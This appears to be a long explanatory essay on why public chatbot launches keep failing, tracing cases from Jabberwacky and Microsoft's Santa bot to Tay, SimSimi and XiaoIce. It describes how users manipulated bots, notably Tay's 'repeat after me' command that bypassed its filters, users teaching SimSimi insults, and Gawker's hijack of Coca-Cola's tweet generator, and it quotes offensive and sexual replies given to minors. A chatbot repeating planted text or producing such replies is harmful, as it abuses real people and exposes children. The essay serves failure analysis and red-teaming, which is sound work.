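# Why chatbot launches keep failing in the same ways

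## What counts as the same chatbot failure, and five explanations for its return

Since the 2000s, companies have released many chatbots, which are programs that converse with people in writing or speech. Most of the failed launches followed the same sequence. A company releases the bot, users share its offensive or false replies within hours or days, and the company apologizes and restricts the bot or takes it down. Months or years later another bot fails the same way, often at another company and sometimes at the same one. Microsoft's Tay, a bot on Twitter, was producing racist and sexist posts within 24 hours of its launch in March 2016, and Fortune (2016) reported the shutdown and the apology that same week. In August 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, which, according to the trade outlet Verdict, claimed that Donald Trump was still president and allegedly repeated antisemitic conspiracy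 theories. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* (2026) reports that the retailer removed talking AI toys for children in December 2026 after tests found disturbing content and dangerous advice. It is puzzling that newspaper coverage of Tay around the world did so little to prevent the later failures.

A *deployment failure* is harmful or false behaviour by a public chatbot that leads its maker to apologize or to restrict or withdraw the chatbot, or leads an authority to act.

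### Where a reply comes from

How much a chatbot's makers could have learned from an earlier bot's failure depends partly on how the two bots work. There are roughly four kinds of chatbot.

A scripted bot uses replies, or templates for replies, that a person wrote in advance. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, worked this way. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (2022) gives one of its rules, which pairs the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME) with the template (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). Each 0 matches any run of words, and 3 stands for whatever filled the third place in the pattern. If a user types "you hate me", the program answers "what makes you think I hate you". *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024) likens such programs to a decision tree with a clear set of possible outputs at each step. An offensive reply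 can therefore only be a line whose writer didn't foresee where in a conversation it would appear, or a template that repeated the user's words.

A retrieving bot picks its replies from a store of things people have said. Cleverbot, a web bot that the British programmer Rollo Carpenter launched in 2008, searches its saved conversations for a line like the user's and replies with what a human once answered to it. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes how Lee Luda, a South Korean bot, chose its replies from 100 million private messages. Those replies revealed names, addresses and bank account numbers, as Kim (2021) reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*. A retrieving bot can repeat anything in its store to a stranger, and where the store also grows from live conversations, users can deliberately add insults to it.

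A neural network trained on a very large collection of conversations, such as exchanges from Twitter, Reddit or film subtitles, learns to map a message directly to a reply instead of looking up a prewritten line. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) explain in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* that these models reproduce the derogatory associations in their training data and can even amplify them. Cleaning the data is not always enough, and Dinan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a bot trained on clean data still answered abuse with apparent flirtation or with aggression. Developers can add an *output filter*, a word list or classifier that blocks or replaces a reply before the user sees it, but the filter acts only after the model has produced the reply.

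Some makers also use *online learning*, in which a bot learns from users' messages while it is running, so the public supplies training data. Tay is the usual example, although PCWorld noted that Microsoft had not said how the attack on it worked and that many people suspected a simple "repeat after me" command.

Large language models learn to continue text of all kinds, including conversation. *Taming the Beast* (2021) describes the dialogue so far as a prefix and the reply as its continuation. A likely continuation may be false, which leads to *hallucination*, a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) attributes hallucination to unclear limits to a model's knowledge, noisy training data and memorized errors. The model's guesses are therefore a new source of bad output, in addition to the training data,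 which was already one.

Real products combine these techniques. For example, developers often add retrieval to a generative model because the model alone can draw only on what it learned in training. One bot can therefore fail at several of these points, and outsiders often cannot tell where it failed.

### The harm and the omission behind it

A *recurrence* is a failure of a kind that someone had publicly documented before the system launched. Whether a failure qualifies depends almost entirely on what counts as the same kind.

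Take two cases nineteen years apart. In December 2007 Microsoft shut down an automated Santa Claus that it had made for children to message. HeraldNet's *Microsoft muffles foul-mouthed Santa* (2007) tells how a chat with a man's underage nieces about eating pizza had turned to sex. Microsoft's statement, printed in CBS News' *Sexual Santa-bot; Microsoft Surely on the Naughty List*, says that the company first removed language from the bot's "automated script", was not satisfied with the result, and discontinued it. In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie from its App Store worldwide. Talkie is a companion app from the Shanghai firm MiniMax, with 11 million monthly users by the count of Sorace (2026), in *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*. Media reports had alleged that its characters sent sexualised messages to minors, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Pulls MiniMax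 AI Chatbot From App Store Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026). (Apple is a distributor, neither the maker nor a public authority, so the case sits at the edge of the definition of a deployment failure.)

The harm in both cases is sexual talk with minors, but the technical causes differ. Santa had a script, so someone could delete lines from it. AI generates Talkie's characters, so they have no scripted lines to delete. Even an engineer who remembered the 2007 repair perfectly could not have applied it in 2026.

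A test would have carried over, though, because a tester can pose as a child with a bot of any design. A writer for The Register, the technology site that broke the Santa story, repeated the chat and got the same kind of answer, so a tester could presumably have got it before launch. Such a test is a simple form of *red-teaming*, which means having people or programs try to make a system misbehave before release.

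Failures therefore recur at two levels. The visible harm that returns is hatred, falsehood, leaked personal data or sexual talk with minors. An omission behind the harm may also return, when a company fails to test the bot with hostile or vulnerable users in mind, leaves complaints unread, or opens the bot to far more people than its tests covered.

Disaster research has long made a similar distinction. Choularton (2001) argued that organizations do learn from disasters, but that superficial learning is common and fundamental lessons are harder to learn. Deleting Santa's line would be superficial learning. Barry Turner, a pioneer of this research, compared public inquiries into three major disasters and listed neglect of outside complaints among the common causes. In Turner's scheme, as described in *Barry Turner*, such neglect belongs to an incubation stage, when the conditions for a disaster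 build up unnoticed until some event triggers it.

Records of AI failures describe the harm much better than they describe what developers failed to do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites a database entry that attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups to "distributional bias". That label may well be correct, but it doesn't explain why the company released the bot in that state. An early timeline of AI failures, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), includes only the first occurrence of each failure. This is a reasonable way to keep a list short, but it leaves out recurrences, even though the paper notes that the same problems often return in later years.

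### Five explanations

Each of the five explanations for recurrence commits whoever holds it to something one can check.

The most familiar explanation is lost *organizational memory*, meaning what an organization retains from its past in people, documents, tools, routines and structures. A firm learns something from a failure but then loses the lesson, perhaps because the report goes unread or a test stops working and nobody repairs it. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, found that the organizations involved in several disasters outside computing could not put together what earlier incidents had shown and get it to the people who needed it. One example is the FBI, whose computers allowed only one-word searches, so field agents could not have looked up "flight schools". If chatbot makers forget in this way, repeats should become more likely as years pass. They should be rarer where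 the first failure left something durable, such as a *post-mortem* (a written account of what happened, why, and what will change) or a test that every later bot has to pass.

Staff turnover is a narrower version of the same idea. People take the lesson with them when they leave, so a firm could keep every document and still repeat the failure. If this explanation is right, repeat failures should follow departures and be rare where the staff stayed.

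Perhaps the people in charge knew the risk and launched anyway because they expected to lose more by waiting. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, introduced the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and described technology companies as famous for their "penchant to move quickly without evaluating all potential bad outcomes". McGregor hoped that a shared list of bad outcomes would make it impossible to proceed in ignorance. If incentives are the main cause, however, these launches did not result from ignorance. One would expect to find written warnings from before the launch, releases bunched around those of a rival, and more repeats where earlier failures had done their makers little harm. The way developers evaluate their systems adds a less obvious incentive. Dinan and colleagues point out that developers often score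 conversational systems on how human-like or engaging they are, and that none of the usual measures takes safety directly into account.

McGregor blames poor sharing between firms. Aviation keeps a common database of accidents and incidents, but AI had no such shared record, so companies kept making the same mistakes. They lacked *vicarious learning*, which is learning from another organization's experience. If this explanation is right, repeats should occur mostly at newcomers, and well-known failures should return less often than obscure ones. Tay's fame seems to count against the second prediction, but the press could report mainly the harm. Microsoft admitted a "critical oversight" and, as Fortune noted, did not elaborate. Other companies could learn that a bot might turn racist within a day, but almost nothing about which check had been missing. Poor sharing may therefore explain repeated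 omissions better than repeated harms.

The last explanation is that the problem is technical: developers knew about the earlier failures but did not know how to fix them. Dinan and colleagues, several of whom worked at Facebook (now Meta), wrote in 2021 that safety in conversational systems was "by no means solved" and might require a much better grasp of language and social life than systems then had. If this explanation is right, the same failure should appear at every firm that uses the technique, however careful, and should fade across the industry and not return once someone finds a fix.

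However, "no known remedy" can be applied too broadly as an explanation. McGregor describes a social network whose translation feature turned "good morning" into "attack them", after which police arrested the user. No technical method could prevent such errors at the time, but a company could still clearly label the text as a machine translation. A firm that cannot stop its bot from inventing facts can use *staged release*, opening the system to successively larger groups with a check before each step. An unsolved flaw therefore explains why a model misbehaves, but not why the company released it to the whole public on the first day.

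Several of these explanations could easily be true at once. We can distinguish between them by comparing cases that share some conditions and differ in others.

| Comparison | What stays roughly the same | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Same firm, years apart | The owner and, in principle, its archive | A repeat cannot be for want of another firm's lesson. If the people from the first launch still worked there, turnover drops out too. |
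| Same firm, months apart | Most of the staff, the market, the technology | Forgetting and departures have had little time to work. Incentives and unsolved flaws remain, and so does a lesson that never got from one team to another. |
| Same system, two countries | The maker and the core technology | Failure in only one country is hard to blame on an incurable flaw; the users, the filters or the law must have differed. Failure in both is what such a flaw would produce. |
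| Different firms | The technology, sometimes the market | The second firm had no failure of its own to forget. If its staff demonstrably knew of the first case, ignorance of that case drops out as well. |

The comparison over months is probably the most informative of the four. Over many years, nearly everything at a firm changes, including the technology, so almost any explanation could fit a repeated failure.

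### The launches nobody hears about

All of this is based on failed launches, which are the ones that make news. Journalists have nothing to report when a company reads about Tay, tests its own bot harder and postpones the release. They usually don't hear about a *near miss* either, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A list of failures therefore can't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the launches that went well.

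A count of failures can mislead even on its own. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such counts mix three quantities: how much people use the systems, how often a given amount of use does harm, and how likely anyone is to observe and report the harm. If we treat the count as the product of the three, it quadruples when use and the likelihood that harm is observed and reported both double, even if the rate of harm stays the same.

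Chatbots are especially prone to this. As an example of the incidents most likely to enter a database, Mengesha and colleagues describe a US-based chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a public statement from the company, a description that closely fits Tay. Counting entries is also unreliable because a single entry can cover many conversations. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, and found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The two entries represented two cases of harm, while the twelve represented somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025.

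Comparisons between companies have the same problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. These counts don't measure carelessness, because the databases rely on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking firms, and heavy use would also raise a company's count. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) sensibly makes no claim about incidents in general and compares similar incidents that did and did not draw a response. Records of those responses don't show what works, either. Popchanovska and colleagues gathered 9,705 incident entries and classified the reported responses in 6,893 of them, but they state that a reported response may never have happened and that their scheme does not measure whether it prevented a recurrence.

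Incident databases leave out successful launches, so they can't show on their own whether turnover makes repeated failures more likely. If key people had left before seven out of ten repeated failures, but also before seven out of ten successful launches, their leaving would have made no visible difference. Even without data on successes, one repeated failure by an unchanged team is enough to show that a failure can return without turnover.

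## Web and messaging chatbots before 2016

By the time Microsoft released Tay in March 2016, people had been chatting with bots on websites and messaging services for almost twenty years. Developers and researchers had seen users abuse bots, teach them insults and trick an automated account into publishing Nazi propaganda, and a few developers had found remedies. How much of this a company could have known in 2016 depends on what had been published and where.

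### Bots made of their users' words

Rollo Carpenter put Jabberwacky, the predecessor of Cleverbot, on the web in 1997. Like Cleverbot, it replied from saved conversations, and it was an early case of online learning because it added users' messages to that store, as De Angeli and Carpenter explain in *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*. It had no built-in knowledge of any language. Most users had said they were human, so Jabberwacky often claimed to be human too, and it accused users of being robots because users had accused it of the same.

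Cleverbot drew on a larger store of conversations. Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human* counts about 65 million since 1997, which must include Jabberwacky's years. A rival developer, writing in Game Developer, put the database at 45 million lines and called the result a contradictory mash-up without a clear personality. Such a bot poses a further problem for a company because its staff have not written the bot's lines and may not have read them.

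Jabberwacky nonetheless ran in public for years. De Angeli and Carpenter describe it as generally well behaved because "the great majority of bad manners, obscenities, and abusive language" had been filtered out. Carpenter was judging his own bot, and the paper doesn't explain how the filtering worked. Still, anyone who read the paper could see that a bot that learns from the public needs a filter.

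### What people typed to Jabberwacky

For the same paper, De Angeli and Carpenter measured how users behaved, using the log for Monday 22 November 2004. It recorded 716 visits to the chat page, of which they discarded 200 that contained no conversation. From the rest, they took all 103 conversations in which the user had typed more than 20 messages and a random selection of shorter ones, for a total of 146, each from a different internet address. They then dropped ten that were mostly in languages other than English.

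They then reduced the users' words to stems, so that "insult" and "insulting" count as one. Of the 2,625 stems, they kept the 147 that occurred at least ten times and could be nouns, adjectives or main verbs. About 10% of the stems, apparently of these 147, were insulting or offensive. The F-word came up 70 times, slightly more often than "computer" and less often than "love". Fourteen conversations were mainly about hard-core sex, which the paper gives as 11% of the English-language sample (14 out of 136 is closer to 10%). Jabberwacky avoided the topic, asking one of these users, "Want to debate it philosophically?", but they still kept going for ten turns on average.

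The sample contains all the long conversations but only some of the short ones, so 11% is not the share of visitors who wanted to talk about sex. Similarly, the one-tenth figure covers only the frequent stems, not all words. But Tysome (2006) made a much stronger claim in the Times Higher Education article *Rude awakening for art of artificial intelligence*, that "10 per cent of words used were offensive".

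The most useful finding for anyone planning a launch was probably about testing. In an earlier study, De Angeli and colleagues had asked a group of people to chat with a bot for a week and hand in their logs. Some abused it, but less often and less harshly than Jabberwacky's visitors did. De Angeli and Carpenter explain the difference by suggesting that people restrain themselves when they know researchers will read what they type. If they are right, a company that tests a bot on its own employees will see much less abuse than it will get from the public after launch.

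De Angeli and Carpenter concluded that bots need strategies for handling abuse, but they were concerned with the bot's believability and with manners between people and machines. They barely considered that a bot might repeat the abuse to its next user, perhaps because Jabberwacky's filter caught most of it.

### SimSimi and other bots that users taught to insult

SimSimi, an app from the South Korean company ISMaker that dates from 2002, passed on what one user taught it to others. The BBC's *Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi* describes a "teach" function that lets a user enter some text and the reply SimSimi should give when anybody else types it. Users could therefore choose what would trigger an insult, whereas with Jabberwacky they had to hope that a later conversation would bring it up.

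In early 2012 SimSimi became a hit in Thailand within weeks. It often made offensive remarks when users typed certain names, especially those of politicians, according to The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot*. The information minister threatened to prosecute users who posted libellous replies, even ones the program had generated. On 3 February PRI (2012) reported that the developer had agreed to accept a list of Thai curse words and remove them from the bot. The BBC later wrote that Thailand had banned the app, but PRI and Saiyasombut (2012), in *Foul-mouthed chat app has Thai Cultural Heralds up in arms*, mention only the agreement to remove words.

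Removing curse words does little to stop insults made of ordinary words. By March 2017 SimSimi was the most downloaded app in Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*, and users were typing in their own names to see what others had taught it about them. When a reporter typed "Suzanne", SimSimi answered "is gay", according to IBTimes UK's *What is SimSimi?* SimSimi suspended access in Ireland on 29 March 2017, and a suspension in Brazil followed in April 2018. Both suspensions came after Tay, so of these SimSimi episodes, a developer in early 2016 could have known only about the Thai one.

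ISMaker evidently knew that users could teach SimSimi abusive replies and kept the feature, so forgetting doesn't explain SimSimi's record well. The app's description in the Windows store, quoted in The City's *The digital playground bully* (2017), said that the replies were "totally taught by users" and that some "abusers" were making SimSimi say nasty words. ISMaker presumably kept the feature because teaching the bot was the app's whole appeal. The later App Store description includes an age restriction and a concession that "perfect safety cannot be guaranteed".

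In August 2012 the studio 36 You added a chat mode to Boyfriend Maker, a dating game rated 4+, reportedly using SimSimi's engine. SimSimi's own App Store app was rated 17+ and let users report or block replies. Boyfriend Maker disappeared from the App Store later that year, days after a reviewer received a reply that seemed to refer to sex with underage and unconscious people. PocketGamer.biz's *Sexually loaded virtual dating app Boyfriend Maker pulled from App Store* could not establish whether Apple or the studio had removed it.

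Pocket Gamer's *Boyfriend Maker 'sex scandal' proves the App Store's gates are wide open* suggests that 36 You had not realised what the engine could produce. It adds that the replies were so random that Apple might have missed the problem even after several hours of testing. That seems too generous, because users were already complaining in their reviews about "filthy" replies.

The closest parallel to Tay was Bot or Not?, a small web game Anthony Garvan made in 2014. A Washington Post article carried by NDTV retells what happened. Players chatted with a partner and guessed whether it was a person or a bot, and the bot learned from these conversations. After the game spread on Reddit, Garvan typed "Hi!" to the bot and it answered with a racial slur. A handful of users had worked out that it reused what people told it and had spammed it with racist messages. Garvan removed the slurs and changed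 the game to mildly tease anyone who tried to put them back, which at least partly fixed the problem. He published this account only in March 2016, after Tay had failed.

### A script can fail too

SmarterChild, which the start-up ActiveBuddy launched on AOL's messaging service in 2001, learned nothing from users. Its staff wrote every answer. It seems to support what one might expect, that such a bot would be safe from these problems. Hsu (2025), in *SmarterChild*, reports that the engineers made a simple programming language so that non-technical writers, including schoolteachers and a rock musician, could write the answers.

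ActiveBuddy built SmarterChild to supply information such as stock quotes and weather, but 97% of its users, many of them teenagers, just chatted with it for fun. A musician spent a weekend on its "profanity handler", a database of swear words with scripted comebacks such as "are all humans so rude?", which made the bot more popular. In Hsu's view, SmarterChild would not give false, dangerous or otherwise problematic answers because people had written them.

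Microsoft's Santa, a bot for children that talked about oral sex, is a good reason to doubt that having people write a chatbot's replies is enough to keep them appropriate. On 12 October 2006, Microsoft announced that it was buying SmarterChild's maker, by then called Colloquis (BetaNews, *Microsoft Plans Windows Live Agents*, 2006). It planned to use the firm's technology for bots on its own messaging service, Windows Live Messenger. Two months later, in *For a Jolly Good Time, Chat With Santa on Windows Live Messenger* (2006), Microsoft invited children to add Santa to their contact lists and talk about presents and reindeer. Messenger then had more than 255 million active accounts. Microsoft switched Santa on again in early December 2007, and problems began within days.

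On Monday 3 December, a writer for The Register followed up the complaint from the girls' uncle by repeatedly inviting Santa to eat pizza. *Microsoft Releases Dirty Santa Chatbot On Unsuspecting Children!*, published by Consumerist, reprints the transcript. When the writer types "Eat it", Santa replies "You want me to eat what?!?", adds "It's fun to talk about oral sex" and then suggests changing the subject. When the writer calls Santa a dirty bastard, Santa replies "I think you're dirty bastard."

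Santa's remark about oral sex looks like a deflection that someone had written in advance. A scriptwriter had probably expected users to talk dirty, made "eat it" or something similar a trigger, and supplied a line for changing the subject. But the line itself named oral sex, and the trigger could not distinguish the slang from a message about eating pizza. The "dirty bastard" reply, with its missing article, looks like an ELIZA-style template that put the user's insult after "I think you're". If this reading is right, the girls saw a safeguard written with adults in mind.

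It is unclear who wrote these lines. Adam Sohn, a Microsoft spokesman, said the company had not known about the foul language in Santa's code and did not suspect an employee prank, HeraldNet reported. The lines may have come with the software. Microsoft's agents included ready-made small talk on topics such as love and hate, which customers were supposed to revise for their own bots, according to Kartones's *Windows Live Agents*. None of the coverage establishes that Santa used this small talk, or even that it ran on Colloquis's technology.

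Consumerist found that after Microsoft's first deletions, the Santa chatbot responded to talk of oral sex with "Let's talk about something else, like what you want for Christmas." This was a reasonable fix for one reply, but it didn't show that the rest of the script was safe. Microsoft disabled Santa on Tuesday 4 December.

Sohn blamed somebody for "pushing this thing to make it do things it wasn't supposed to do". But the user had only offered Santa pizza several times, which a stubborn child might well do too. Unlike Jabberwacky's database, the script did not grow while the bot was running, so someone at Microsoft could have read it, or at least searched it for sexual words, before children used the bot.

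### Watson's vocabulary and Coca-Cola's dancing bananas

A system can pick up bad language from the text its makers give it, even without hostile users. Around 2011 Eric Brown, a researcher at IBM, tried to teach slang to Watson, the computer that had beaten human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He used Urban Dictionary, a website that defines slang and is full of profanity. *Teaching IBM's Watson the meaning of 'OMG'* (Lev-Ram, 2013) reports that Watson could not tell polite words from rude ones and in one test answered a researcher's question with "bullshit".

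Brown's 35-person team wrote a filter against swearing and removed the dictionary from Watson's memory. Lev-Ram adds that Watson had also picked up bad habits from Wikipedia, so removing one website could not have fully solved the problem. Watson swore during tests, so this was a near miss, one of the few from those years that the press reported.

Coca-Cola's #MakeItHappy campaign on Twitter failed in February 2015. An algorithm that did no learning rearranged the text of tweets carrying the hashtag into pictures, such as a smiling mouse or dancing bananas, and the company's account posted them. A staff member at the news site Gawker found that the account would publish a white nationalist slogan in the shape of a balloon dog. Gawker then built a bot, @MeinCoke, that tweeted passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* and tagged them for the campaign. Coca-Cola's account republished several of them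 over a few hours before the campaign's staff noticed, according to The Drum's *Coca-Cola scraps #MakeItHappy Twitter promo following Gawker hijack* (2015).

The company deleted the tweets and switched off the generator. In a statement printed by Food Dive, it blamed Gawker, much as Sohn had blamed whoever was pushing Santa. ClickZ's *Coca-Cola Duped Into Tweeting Racist Content* quotes Gawker's editor, Max Read, as arguing that the trick was "not particularly different from asking for a retweet". But a Coca-Cola employee would have read the text before an ordinary retweet, a difference that matters to anyone who automates a public account.

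### Who would have come across any of this

Academic papers covered the behaviour of users best. *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners* (De Angeli and Brahnam, 2008) argued that people treat talking computers less like people than earlier research had assumed. Its references list two workshops on the abuse of interactive technologies, held in Rome in 2005 and Montreal in 2006. *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents* (De Angeli, 2009) asked whether such bots require new moral principles. This work appeared in publications for specialists in human-computer interaction, which an interface designer had more reason to read than an engineer who trained models on Twitter conversations.

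The press covered the harms, but each story reached different readers. Marketing staff could read about Coca-Cola in The Drum or ClickZ, app developers about Boyfriend Maker in Pocket Gamer, and business readers about Watson in Fortune. General news outlets covered Santa and SimSimi, but mostly as curiosities. A developer who followed only one of these trades would have seen one odd story and missed the pattern. The Washington Post covered Bot or Not?, Coca-Cola and Watson together only after Tay had failed.

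The people who had built the bots knew most of the remedies. Carpenter knew how to filter a bot that learned from strangers, ActiveBuddy's writers knew how to answer abuse, and Garvan knew how quickly a few users could spoil a bot. Little of this was in a form that another team could readily use, so a newcomer would have had to search for it or ask.

Microsoft had more relevant experience than a newcomer. Its own Santa bot had failed, and it had bought Colloquis, a firm with years of experience of teenagers swearing at a bot. InternetNews' *Microsoft Acts Naturally* reported that the 36 employees would stay on in their existing offices. François Huet, a lead developer of Microsoft's Messenger agents, later said "we joined Microsoft" in an interview with Darren, in *Windows Live Agents*. Neither source shows whether any of them were still there in 2016 or whether anyone asked them about Tay.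 Hsu notes that Microsoft's voice assistant, Cortana, used machine learning developed in-house and none of Colloquis's technology, so at least one later team at the company started without the old code.

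## Microsoft's Tay and what the company did afterwards, 2016–2019

Microsoft opened Tay to the public on 23 March 2016. Its research division and the Bing team had built the bot to write like a 19-year-old American girl. Americans aged 18 to 24 could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft presented the project as research on how people converse and advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, the developers had started it off with anonymized public data and material by comedians.

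### Sixteen hours on Twitter

The most detailed timeline is on a blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Its author worked from tweets and message-board posts, had no access to Tay's code and gave no time zone. At 11:00 someone started a thread about Tay on /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose users enjoy provoking people. For almost six hours they taunted Tay more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked. At about 16:50, a Twitter user stumbled on an undocumented command. If a message told Tay to "repeat after me", Tay posted the words that followed. Five minutes later another user posted instructions on 4chan, with an example.

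BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then told it to "repeat after me", and Tay posted the remark. Tay also had a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and put a message over it, and someone sent it Hitler's face.

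Some of the abuse was directed at real people. According to an article on techyes, Tay called the game developer Zoe Quinn a misogynistic slur. Quinn had been a target of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. Tay had a prepared reply about Gamergate, but apparently no safeguard for the campaign's targets.

Just after midnight Tay posted that it needed sleep, and Microsoft took it offline. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a university case study, reports that Tay ran for under 16 hours. eWeek counted over 96,000 tweets on the account, which works out to about 100 a minute. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst of them, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. If the blog and eWeek used the same time zone, the instructions for misusing Tay had been public for about seven hours when Microsoft took it offline.

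On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, promised that Tay would return only when the company was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later Microsoft accidentally re-released Tay on Twitter while testing it, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article in the AI Incident Database. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police and then repeated "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. These tweets mentioned Tay's own username, so they appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. According to Know Your Meme, Tay posted 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes before Microsoft withdrew it again.

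In the second failure, a bot under test could post from the public account. This was an ordinary release-control mistake that could happen with any software, and trolls had no evident part in it.

### What Tay learned from its users, if anything

There is less evidence that Tay learned its hateful language from the people who talked to it than the claim's popularity suggests. Most retellings assume it did. BuzzFeed News, for example, wrote that Tay absorbed users' abuse and began to repeat it unprompted.

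Exploring Possibility Space made the same claim at first but withdrew it after a search found no cases in which Tay had reused a planted phrase. Tay seemed to repeat the text once, directly after the command, and trolls then spread it by retweeting it or posting a picture of it. A picture that leaves out the command makes the tweet look spontaneous, and some press reports appear to have relied on such pictures.

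The command doesn't explain everything Tay said. Without being told to repeat anything, Tay answered a question about the comedian Ricky Gervais by linking him to Hitler and atheism. The blog's author read this as a typical error of a program that recombines phrases from a large body of text, which can happen without anyone maliciously teaching it. In an Ethics Unwrapped example that looks more like learning, a user told Tay that Jews had probably carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Tay soon stated the claim as fact. But the case study doesn't report what other users typed in between.

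According to a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, a copy of which is hosted by Hack Liberty, users poisoned Tay's training data. Microsoft helped compile the catalogue, so the entry deserves some weight. But the only source it cites is Lee's post of 25 March, in which Lee wrote that attackers had exploited a vulnerability and did not mention training data. Many of the worst tweets probably came from the repeat command, and only Microsoft's logs could show how much Tay also learned from users.

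The lesson for others depends on whether Tay went wrong by learning or by following a command to repeat users' words. If it went wrong by learning, its makers faced a fairly new technical problem, but repeat commands were not new in 2016. The blog's author found "repeat after me" among the rules of ALICE, an older scripted bot, and Fortune pointed out that SmarterChild had also repeated users' statements.

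### The "critical oversight"

In its first statement to the press, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" (reprinted in Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet*, 2016). In his post *Learning from Tay's introduction*, Lee also called the episode a coordinated attack, but he apologized and took full responsibility for not having foreseen the possibility.

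According to Lee's post, Microsoft had "planned and implemented a lot of filtering", run extensive user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions before the launch. Lee wrote that the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience. A team can meet that aim without ever asking anyone to make the bot say something vile. De Angeli and Carpenter had suggested about a decade earlier that people hold back when researchers will read their messages, so the participants in even a large and diverse user study may have been polite to Tay.

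The claim about filtering is harder to judge because the accounts conflict. Fortune reported that Microsoft apparently had no automated filters on specific terms, and Spokane Public Radio reported that Tay seemed to lack the usual ban on words such as "Hitler" and "genocide". But sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity. Tay may have had filters that the repeat command bypassed. One tweet that Microsoft deleted called for genocide and included a racial slur that even a basic vulgarity filter ought to have stopped.

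Lee wrote that although Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse, it "had made a critical oversight for this specific attack". He didn't say what the attack was or what the company had overlooked. Exploring Possibility Space suggested that developers had probably used "repeat after me" for their own testing and forgotten to remove it. BuzzFeed News described it as a game, which would mean that Microsoft had built it for users. A team that leaves a test command in a public product needs a better inventory of its features, whereas a team that designs a repeating game for Twitter needs someone to ask what people will make it repeat. An engineer at another company who read Lee's post to avoid the same failure could not tell which mistake to check for.

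The word "specific" also narrows the lesson. If one particular attack was the problem, Microsoft could solve it by deleting the command or filtering the text after it. The more general lesson is that strangers will attack a public bot and will find vulnerabilities its makers don't know about. Preparing for that requires other work, such as red-teaming, a staged release, watching what the bot posts, and deciding in advance who may switch it off.

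Larson wrote that week, in *Microsoft is really sorry about its racist AI bot*, that developers "must account for the trolls". Quinn said that every designer should ask "How could this be used to hurt someone". Lee's post partly covers both points. He wrote that Microsoft was working on the specific vulnerability and would try to anticipate malicious intent. Anyone can check the fix by typing "repeat after me", but a company has to turn the broader aim into particular tests and rules before anybody can tell whether it has been carried out.

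A company's next chatbot failure gives some indication of what it learned from the last one. If the same trick works again, the company didn't even learn to guard against that trick. If the new bot fails through a different weakness that nobody thought to test, the company probably learned to guard against the first trick but not to look for others.

### XiaoIce and the 40 million

Microsoft had a reason to feel safe launching Tay. Lee wrote that some 40 million people in China were using XiaoIce, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. This had made the company wonder whether such a bot would be as captivating in a radically different culture, he wrote, and Tay was its first attempt to find out.

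*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an insider account of XiaoIce's history. Microsoft launched the chatbot on 29 May 2014, and within 72 hours users had added it to 1.5 million group chats. It had 20 million users by August 2015 and 150 million a year later. Lee's figure is consistent with these numbers, although the paper counts everyone who had subscribed as an "active user".

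When Tay launched, XiaoIce chose its replies from a store of existing ones. Its developers did not add a neural network that writes new replies until 2017. The store holds pairs of messages and replies, which the developers collected from the internet and, after XiaoIce launched, from its own conversations. Programs label each pair's topic, mood and other features before it is used. The developers discard pairs with personal information or inappropriate content and keep only replies that suit XiaoIce's character. For each message from a user, XiaoIce retrieves up to 400 candidate replies, scores them, and picks one at random from those above a threshold. If the message contains improper content, or no candidate is suitable, XiaoIce gives a reply that a person wrote in advance.

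By 2018, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations. It therefore reused responses that users had prompted, on a vast scale, but only after the filter had removed some of them. Tay's repeat command, by contrast, immediately posted a stranger's words in public.

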